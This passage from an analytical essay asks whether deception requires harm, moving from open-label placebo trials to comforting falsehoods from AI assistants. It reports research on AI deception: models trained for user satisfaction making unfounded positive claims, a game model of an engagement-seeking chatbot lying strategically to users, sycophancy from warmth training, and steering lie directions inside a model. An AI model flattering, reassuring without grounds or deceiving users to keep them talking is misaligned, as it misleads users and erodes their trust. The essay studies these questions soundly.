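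| Open-label placebo | 91 |
| Double-blind placebo | 100 |

Patients who took no pills improved more than half as much as patients who knowingly took inert ones, perhaps because people join trials when their symptoms are at their worst. A doctor who gives a patient an inert pill and sees him get better would easily credit the pill with all of the improvement. Knowingly taking inert pills added about 38 points of improvement, and not knowing whether the pills were inert added about 10 more, a difference that was not statistically significant.

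Patients in the double-blind group knew that their capsules might contain either peppermint oil or nothing active, so nobody had deceived them. The trial therefore compares patients who know that their pill is inert with patients who are unsure, but includes none whose doctor has convinced them that a placebo is a drug. Researchers rarely deceive sick people in this way, for ethical reasons.

Locher, Frey Nascimento, Kirsch and colleagues (2017), in *Is the rationale more important than deception?*, directly compared deceptive and open placebos in 160 healthy volunteers exposed to painful heat. Some volunteers received a cream that the experimenters falsely described as a painkiller. Others received the same cream described as a placebo, either with or without an explanation of how placebos might work. Volunteers who heard the explanation rated their pain about the same as those who thought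 the cream was a painkiller, while those who knew it was a placebo but heard no explanation rated their pain higher. The groups did not differ in how much heat they could tolerate. With 160 people split into four groups, the study is weak evidence that open placebos with an explanation work as well as deceptive ones, but it gives no support to the idea that relief requires deception.

Some evidence, however, suggests that deception can strengthen a placebo's effect. Vase, Riley and Price (2002), in *A comparison of placebo effects in clinical analgesic trials versus studies of placebo analgesia*, compared two kinds of study. In ordinary painkiller trials, where patients know they may get a placebo, the average placebo effect was 0.15 standard deviations. In experiments designed to study placebos, where researchers often tell people they are getting a powerful painkiller, it was 0.95. The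 studies differed in other ways too, including the kind of pain, but the gap is so large that a confident false description may well add something, at least for short-lived pain in a laboratory.

### Chronic pain and the pooled results

Chronic back pain is the other condition for which researchers have often tested open-label placebos. Carvalho, Caetano, Cunha and colleagues (2016), in *Open-label placebo treatment in chronic low back pain*, randomly assigned 97 patients to three weeks of their usual treatment, either alone or with open-label placebos. Among the 83 who finished, pain fell by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale with the placebos and by 0.2 without them.

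Later trials found smaller effects. Kleine-Borgmann, Schmidt, Hellmann and Bingel (2019), in *Effects of open-label placebo on pain, functional disability, and spine mobility in patients with chronic back pain*, studied 127 patients and found a difference in pain of about 0.7 points after three weeks. Ashar, Sun, Knight and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Label Placebo Injection for Chronic Back Pain With Functional Neuroimaging*, gave about 50 patients a single injection of salt water that they knew to be a placebo. A month later, their pain had fallen about 0.6 points more than that of a similar-sized group that received only usual care. After a year, the difference in pain was gone.

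Fendel, Tiersch, Sölder and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes*, pooled 60 randomised trials, with over 4,000 participants, of open-label placebos for many conditions. The average effect was small, at 0.35 standard deviations, and was larger in patients (0.47) than in healthy volunteers (0.29).

In trials of this sort, the comparison group inevitably knows it got nothing. Patients who volunteered for a new treatment and didn't get it may be disappointed and report worse symptoms, and patients who did get it may report better ones to please the staff. Both tendencies would make open-label placebos look more effective than they are. Comparisons of deceptive placebos with no treatment have the same problem, so it doesn't favour one kind of placebo over the other, but the benefit we are trying to explain may be smaller than the measured one.

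An open-label placebo may also involve a false belief, depending on what the doctor says about it. In many trials, staff have told patients that placebo effects can be powerful. If the true average effect is 0.35 standard deviations, a patient who takes "powerful" literally will expect too much from the pill, even though he knows what is in it. This is a smaller error than believing the pill contains a drug. It would be useful to test a script that simply states the average benefit.

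### Feeling better and getting better

Most of these results rely on patients' own reports. Fendel and colleagues analyzed self-reported and objectively measured outcomes separately, and found that open-label placebos had a small effect on self-reported outcomes and almost none on objective ones.

Placebos that patients can't tell from the drug show a similar gap. In *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma*, Wechsler, Kelley, Boyd and colleagues (2011) gave 39 asthma patients a drug inhaler, a fake inhaler, fake acupuncture and no treatment on different visits. The amount of air patients could blow out in one second rose by about 20% after the drug and about 7% after each of the other three. Yet patients reported nearly as much improvement after the fake treatments (about 45%) as after the drug (50%), and much less after no treatment (21%).

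A patient who reports pain relief has gained something, because the treatment is meant to make him feel less pain. But relief from asthma symptoms without better breathing could be dangerous, because the patient may put off treatment he needs.

The American Medical Association's *Code of Medical Ethics* allows doctors to use a placebo only if the patient knows about it and agrees. The doctor doesn't have to identify the placebo, as long as the patient has consented to receiving one at some point. Under the code, doctors also should not give a placebo merely to pacify a difficult patient.

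If a placebo still helps patients who know what it is, the benefit comes from the ritual of treatment, such as the attention and the routine of taking pills, and not from a false belief about what the pills contain. The irritable bowel trials suggest that most of the placebo benefit in that condition comes from the ritual. A deceived patient who benefits in this way is better off than an untreated one, but no better off than he would have been with the same pill and an honest label, so placebos are a doubtful counterexample to the harm clause. The best evidence that the false belief itself helps comes from laboratory studies of short-lived pain, and even there the comparison is between different studies.

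## Comforting falsehoods from AI assistants

An inert pill seems to keep most of its effect when the doctor tells the patient that it is inert. A comforting falsehood from an AI assistant may lose more of its effect when the user is told that it is false, because the assistant often offers nothing besides the statement itself. A user can't take heart from "your interview went well" if she knows that it didn't.

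The question of whether deception requires harm comes up when an assistant praises a weak short story, reassures a worried user without grounds, or tells a lonely user that it missed her. These users may feel better afterwards, or even do better. The worried user, for example, might sleep and go into her next interview rested.

In the sender-receiver game the sender observes the state, but an assistant often doesn't. It can judge the story because it has read it, but it knows about the interview only what the user, who was there, has told it. Its reassurance still misleads her if she takes it for an informed opinion and becomes more confident of getting a job she has no chance of getting. Telling the lonely user "I missed you" moves her away from the truth if the assistant has no feelings, but nobody can check whether it does. The simplest objection is that the assistant had no basis for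 the claim, whether or not it was false.

A chatbot may be able to mislead people without saying anything false. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) argues that the social cues that make chatbots easy to use also deceive people, who fill in the gaps with what they would expect of a person. On this view, users take part in their own deception, and it is hard to say where assistance stops and deception starts.

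### How the user gains

The caretaker who rings the fire alarm for a gas leak has only one signal and no time to explain. An AI assistant lacks that excuse because it can explain at length, ask what the user plans to do next, and add advice to bad news. If "this story doesn't work" would make the writer give up, the assistant can point to the two pages that do work and suggest starting there. Careful wording could help some users who would respond badly to the blunt truth.

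Comparing the falsehood with silence doesn't help much either. A reply that wrongly calls the interview a success and explains how to write a good follow-up email may leave the user better off than no reply, but that gain comes from the advice.

The remaining benefit comes from the false belief itself. The user sleeps because she thinks the interview went well, and the lonely user feels less lonely because she thinks the assistant missed her. As in the case of the student with the bad essay, the benefit outweighs the loss only if the truth would have been of little use to these users. It would have been useful to the writer, who could have revised the story.

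The developer and the user may also count different things as benefits. Training on users' ratings rewards the answers people approve of, which aren't always the ones that serve them. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that training a model for user satisfaction raised its rate of positive claims about product features it had no information about from 20.9% to 84.5%.

### A chatbot that lies to keep people talking

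*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) uses a mathematical model, without tests on chatbots or users, to ask whether users are worse off when an emotional-support chatbot lies to them. In the model, a user is either in a bad emotional state, and needs support, or in a good one. The chatbot knows which state she is in, but she doesn't. It tells her that her state is bad or that it is good, and she then keeps talking or stops.

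The chatbot gets 1 if the user keeps talking and 0 if she stops. The user gets 1 − x from talking when her state is bad, x from stopping when it is good, and 0 otherwise, where x is between 0 and 1. So she keeps talking only if she thinks the probability that her state is bad is at least x.

Let p be the probability of a bad state before any message. If p is below x, she stops unless the chatbot persuades her. Its best strategy is to say "bad" whenever that is true, and also to say it to a user in a good state with probability

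p(1 − x) / ((1 − p)x).

If it lied any more often, "bad" would no longer convince her.

If p = 0.3, then 30 of every 100 users need support and 70 don't. The chatbot says "bad" to all 30 and to 20 of the 70. All 50 keep talking, because 30 of the 50 need support, which just meets the threshold x = 0.6.

| Chatbot's policy | Users who keep talking | Users' average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0.42 |
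| Lies as often as users will believe it | 50 | 0.42 |
| Always tells the truth | 30 | 0.54 |

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that deception can increase engagement without reducing the user's payoff, which is true on average and compared with silence. They also treat a chatbot that always tells the truth as no better for users than one that says nothing, but this doesn't follow from their payoffs. Truthful messages would bring only the 30 who need support into conversation, which is worth p(1 − x), or 0.12, more per user than silence, and the lies cancel all of that gain.

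The average also hides differences between users. Compared with silence, the 30 users who need support gain 0.4 each and the 20 whom the chatbot misleads lose 0.6 each, so the total gains and losses cancel. Each of the 20 is worse off than she would have been with the truth or with no message, so the lie meets Skyrms's conditions, including the harm clause.

In an extension of the model, users have some sense of their own state. If that sense is right 80% of the time, a chatbot that tries to convince even users who feel fine can lie only a quarter as often as in the original model. Users who need more convincing before they engage also get more honest messages.

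The lie in this model is telling people who are well that they are not, which isn't comforting, despite the paper's title. The model gives the user no payoff for feeling reassured, so it can't show whether a kind falsehood would help her. It does show how a chatbot that profits from conversation could mislead some users without lowering the average.

### Whether users end up better off

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted less interaction with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots, but the results held among the 331 who had continued.

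This evidence is a reason for concern but isn't proof. Almost two-thirds of the first group never answered the second survey, and the researchers could only correct for that statistically. People also chose for themselves whether to use the service, so a user whose friendships were already failing might have turned to a chatbot and felt worse for reasons unrelated to it.

Random assignment deals with that problem. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants chatted with the companion app Replika and others played word games, while surveys tracked their loneliness, self-esteem and social lives. But a difference between the groups would reflect the combined effects of everything the app offers, including attention, distraction, and true and false remarks.

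Testing the effect of the falsehood itself would take something like the placebo trials. One group would get groundless reassurance, another would get equally warm but honest replies, and researchers would ask both groups weeks later how they were and what they had done. None of these studies made that comparison, so none is evidence that a comforting falsehood brings a lasting benefit.

A trial of whether comforting falsehoods help users would need an honest assistant that is equally warm, which may be difficult to build. Based on an analysis of about 440,000 answers, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training also made models more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with what the user already believes. If warmth and inaccuracy tend to occur together, a user may feel better after talking to a warm assistant because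 of its warmth, with the errors as a side effect.

### Kind lies inside a model

An assistant that told only harmless white lies would need a way to distinguish them from other lies. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, looked for such a distinction inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they called for a lie, and recorded the numbers the model computed internally for each. The typical difference between the two sets of numbers gives a direction that researchers can add or subtract while the model writes. Using this direction to steer the model towards honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, even when the prompt told the model to lie.

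The researchers then did the same for white lies and malicious lies. In one test, the user had baked a slightly burnt cake that tasted bad, and the instructions told the model to be a malicious liar. Without steering, it insulted the cake and the baker. When the researchers steered it away from malice, it called the cake divine and compared it to the work of a Paris pastry chef. When they also steered it towards honesty, it admitted that the cake was a bit golden brown but still said it was sure the cake tasted amazing.

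Huan and colleagues assumed from the start that white and malicious lies correspond to opposite directions in the model's activations. The steering worked, which suggests that the model does process kind and cruel lies differently. But it separates them by the kind of lie the prompt asked for, not by what happens to the person who hears it. If the baker takes the next cake to a wedding because of the praise, the activations will still have been those of a white lie.

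They argue that some white lies may be necessary for social or strategic reasons, and that developers should aim to remove the damaging ones and leave the harmless ones. Yet their main example of a task that honesty makes harder is selling a product with known faults. Lies told to make that sale benefit the seller and can lead the customer to buy the wrong thing, so they are not white lies, even if the customer enjoys the conversation.

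Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025) tested whether models understand white lies that other people tell in *TactfulToM*. They built 100 conversations in which someone lies to spare another person's feelings, to get out of an invitation or for similar reasons, and wrote 6,700 questions about who knew what and why the speaker lied. Twelve people who answered a sample of the questions scored above 85% on every task. The best of nine models from 2024 and early 2025 scored below 50% when it had to recognise both that a statement was false and that its motive was kind.

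DeepSeek-V3 recognised 79% of the lies when the conversation contained the plain truth, but 35% when it had to infer the lie from the motive. Models have improved a lot since then, so these scores are probably a poor guide to current assistants. Following a story is also easier than judging whether a falsehood would help the user. In the experiments on paternalistic lies, people resented liars who guessed at what was good for them, and an assistant with a perfect score on this test would still have to guess.

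### Measuring deception, with and without the listener's loss

AI researchers usually measure deception by what a model says or by what the listener comes to believe. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, propose a measure that they call belief misalignment. The world consists of a list of facts, each true (1) or false (0), and the listener has a probability for each. If φ is the list of true values, b₀ the listener's probabilities before the conversation and bₙ those after n messages from the speaker, then

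misalignment = (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖) / n,

where the double bars add up the absolute differences over all the facts. The result is positive if the conversation has left the listener further from the truth. This is close to Fallis and Lewis's definition without the sender-benefit condition, and it has no harm clause.

To see which measure agrees best with people's judgement, the researchers had 20 people rate 60 conversations from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive). Models played both parts in the conversations, and another model judged the individual messages.

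| Measure | What it records | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | How far the listener's beliefs moved from the truth | 0.79 |
| Deceptive regret | How far the listener's beliefs moved in any direction | 0.74 |
| Deception count | Share of messages that the judge calls deceptive | 0.67 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages that the judge calls false | 0.61 |
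| Deception rating | The judge's average rating of the messages | 0.58 |

With 60 conversations, the gap between the top two measures could be due to chance. "Regret" normally means a loss compared with the best available choice, but here it involves no payoffs. None of the five measures includes what the listener lost, so we can't use the comparison to determine whether adding a harm clause would bring a measure closer to people's ratings. The best evidence on that is still Levine and Schweitzer's experiment, in which people rated a false message as more deceptive when it was harmful, but also gave a helpful one a high deception rating.

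The conversations show how a measure without a harm clause scores well-intentioned deception. In one task a seller talks up a house, and in another a nutritionist persuades a patient to live more healthily. Average misalignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.42 for the house task and 0.41 for the nutrition task. A patient who eats better because the nutritionist exaggerated may well have benefited, but his case is scored much like that of a buyer whose time was wasted.

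Liang and colleagues estimated how much each style of misleading talk lowered the value of the products people chose with an assistant's help in a simulated shop. After the assistant was trained for user satisfaction, true but misleading statements lowered that value most, by 0.89 on their scale, while flowery language without content didn't lower it at all. A benchmark that counted only talk that leaves the user worse off would therefore have included the misleading true statements but not the flowery language.

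A benchmark that requires harm can miss a comforting falsehood. Suppose it marks a reply as deceptive only if the reply misleads the user and leaves her worse off than an honest one would have. A user describes an interview in which she lost the job, though she thinks she still has a 0.3 chance of an offer. The assistant says it sounds as though the interview went well, and her estimate rises to 0.7. The reply misleads her, because her estimate is now 0.4 further from the truth. The benchmark measures how well off she is by how she rates her feelings when the conversation ends. She gives a 5 out of 7, and would have given a 3 after an honest reply, so the benchmark records no deception.

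Suppose that an honest reply would have mentioned that she kept interrupting the interviewer. She has another interview on Friday, and knowing this would raise her chance of an offer from 0.2 to 0.3. If the job is worth 40 on the same scale as her mood, the honest reply would be worth 4 more to her by Friday, and the comforting one has left her 2 worse off overall. The benchmark would therefore count the comforting reply as deceptive if it measured effects through Friday, but not if it stopped on the evening of the conversation. Most conversations with an assistant end long before anyone could know whether a reply left the user worse off, and a developer who trained a model to do well on the shorter benchmark would have no reason to train this reply away.

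### What developers tell their assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published rules for how their assistants should behave, and neither makes an exception for helpful white lies. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) holds Anthropic's assistant, Claude, to a stricter standard of honesty than most people hold themselves. Many people think it is fine to say you love a gift you dislike, but Claude is not to do this, according to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Honesty isn't one of the constitution's few absolute rules, but Anthropic wants it "to function as something quite similar to one", a line reproduced in *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*.

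Askell and colleagues want Claude to be honest partly because honesty is a core part of human ethics and partly because of Claude's position. As AI systems gain influence, people need to be able to trust what the systems tell them, and an assistant that talks to so many people can damage that trust with a lie that would seem harmless in a single conversation. They also suggest that Claude may be manipulating someone if it is influencing them in a way they would be upset to learn about. This warning sign depends on what the person would think of the method, and someone who benefited could still be upset.

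OpenAI ranks the rules in its Model Spec by authority. The February 2025 version included the rule "Do not lie", which thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists at user level. A user-level rule gives way when the user asks for something else, such as a role-play. In the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), personalisation can't override anything above the lowest level, which is below user level. So as long as "Do not lie" keeps its rank, a user who picks a friendlier style for her assistant has not asked for white lies. The document objects to flattery on the grounds that it erodes trust.

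According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the October 2025 update also covered users in distress. The assistant should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas, and should avoid language that could add to their isolation or emotional reliance on it. This guidance is directly relevant to an assistant saying "I missed you". An August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

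These rules have no harm clause, but they exist partly to prevent harm. Trust and emotional reliance matter because people lose something when either goes wrong. The rules apply to every conversation, even those in which nobody would have lost anything.

### One friend and one policy

A friend who tells a kind lie knows the person and usually knows whether they could use the truth. An AI assistant often has only one paragraph of information about the person, and it tends to give the same reply to everyone who writes roughly the same paragraph.

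Suppose a million users describe a bad interview. Those who could do nothing with the truth gain 2 from false reassurance, and those who could have learned something from it lose 10. If a share s of them could have used the truth, the average effect of reassuring everybody is

2(1 − s) − 10s = 2 − 12s,

which is positive only if s is below 1/6. With s at 0.1, the policy does good on average, but 100,000 people each lose 10. A friend in the same position could lie to the others and tell these people the truth. On a harm clause that looks at individuals, the assistant has deceived 100,000 people and not the other 900,000, who read the same sentence and believed it too.

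An assistant can learn more about a user by asking questions or remembering earlier conversations, but it would still be guessing what she would want.

Repeated comforting falsehoods do a different kind of damage, and part of it falls on users whose good news is true. Suppose six in ten users who ask whether their interview went well did do well, and the assistant can tell which ones from their accounts. If the assistant is honest, a user who is told "it went well" can be sure that it did. If it says this to everybody, a user who knows the policy should still put her chance of having done well at 0.6. Users who did badly then get no comfort, and users who did well lose the reassurance they were entitled to.

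A policy of telling comforting falsehoods comforts only users who don't know about it, and an assistant's habits are much easier to discover than a friend's. Anyone can submit a deliberately terrible poem, see whether the assistant praises it, and post the result, while testing friends this way would damage the friendships. In the experiments on white lies, people who learned of a helpful lie still liked the liar but relied less on what the liar said. For an assistant used mainly as a source of information, losing that reliance is more serious than losing users' affection. The loss could also spread to many people at once, since ChatGPT alone had over 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, as Abdulhai and colleagues note.

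Scale multiplies the comfort a falsehood gives as well as any harm it does. A developer can also test a policy on thousands of volunteers and change it if it does harm, which nobody can do with a friend's habits. If a careful trial found that some kind of groundless reassurance left nearly everyone better off months later, scale would count in its favour. The objection that users might discover the deception would remain, because a published trial would tell them what the assistant was doing.

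### Dementia, and users who ask for it

Dementia is probably the hardest case for a strict rule. A woman asks a voice assistant when her husband, who died ten years ago, will be home. If the assistant tells her he is dead, she grieves as though for the first time, and that evening she asks again. If it says he'll be back later, she goes on with her afternoon. She can't act on the truth, and it hurts her every time. Nor will the falsehood teach her to distrust the assistant, because she won't remember what it told her.

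One reply is that the assistant could instead ask her what he was like, or whether she misses him, without claiming that he is on his way. This is kinder than stating the bare fact and adds nothing false, but it leaves her old false belief in place, and some philosophers' definitions of deception include sustaining a false belief.

A more practical reply is that the assistant may not know whom it is talking to. The same question could come from someone whose confusion began this morning and who needs a doctor, or from a half-asleep widow who would be horrified by the answer. An exception based on the question's wording would cover them too. Letting the person's carers decide would be safer, since they know the person and can be held responsible for the choice. But the assistant's reassurance could also serve a carer who wants a quiet afternoon.

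A user's own request is a stronger justification, and in simple cases it removes the deception. Someone who writes "tell me my novel is a masterpiece, I need it today" knows that the praise isn't a sincere judgment. Both companies' rules allow it, because OpenAI lets users set the rule aside and Anthropic doesn't count as lies "performative assertions", which, as thezvi explains, include playing a character. The user may still feel better, as people do after a film with a happy ending. This would be the counterpart of the honestly labelled pill, and it would be worth testing how much of the comfort remains when the user knows the praise is insincere.

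A user who asks for a comforting falsehood can later come to believe it. A man might ask an AI companion to say that it misses him when he has been away. At first he knows that it says this because he told it to. After a year of daily conversations, he may believe it, and his request then no longer explains why the words comfort him. The companion is still following his instruction, and it could not tell from his latest message that he has stopped pretending.
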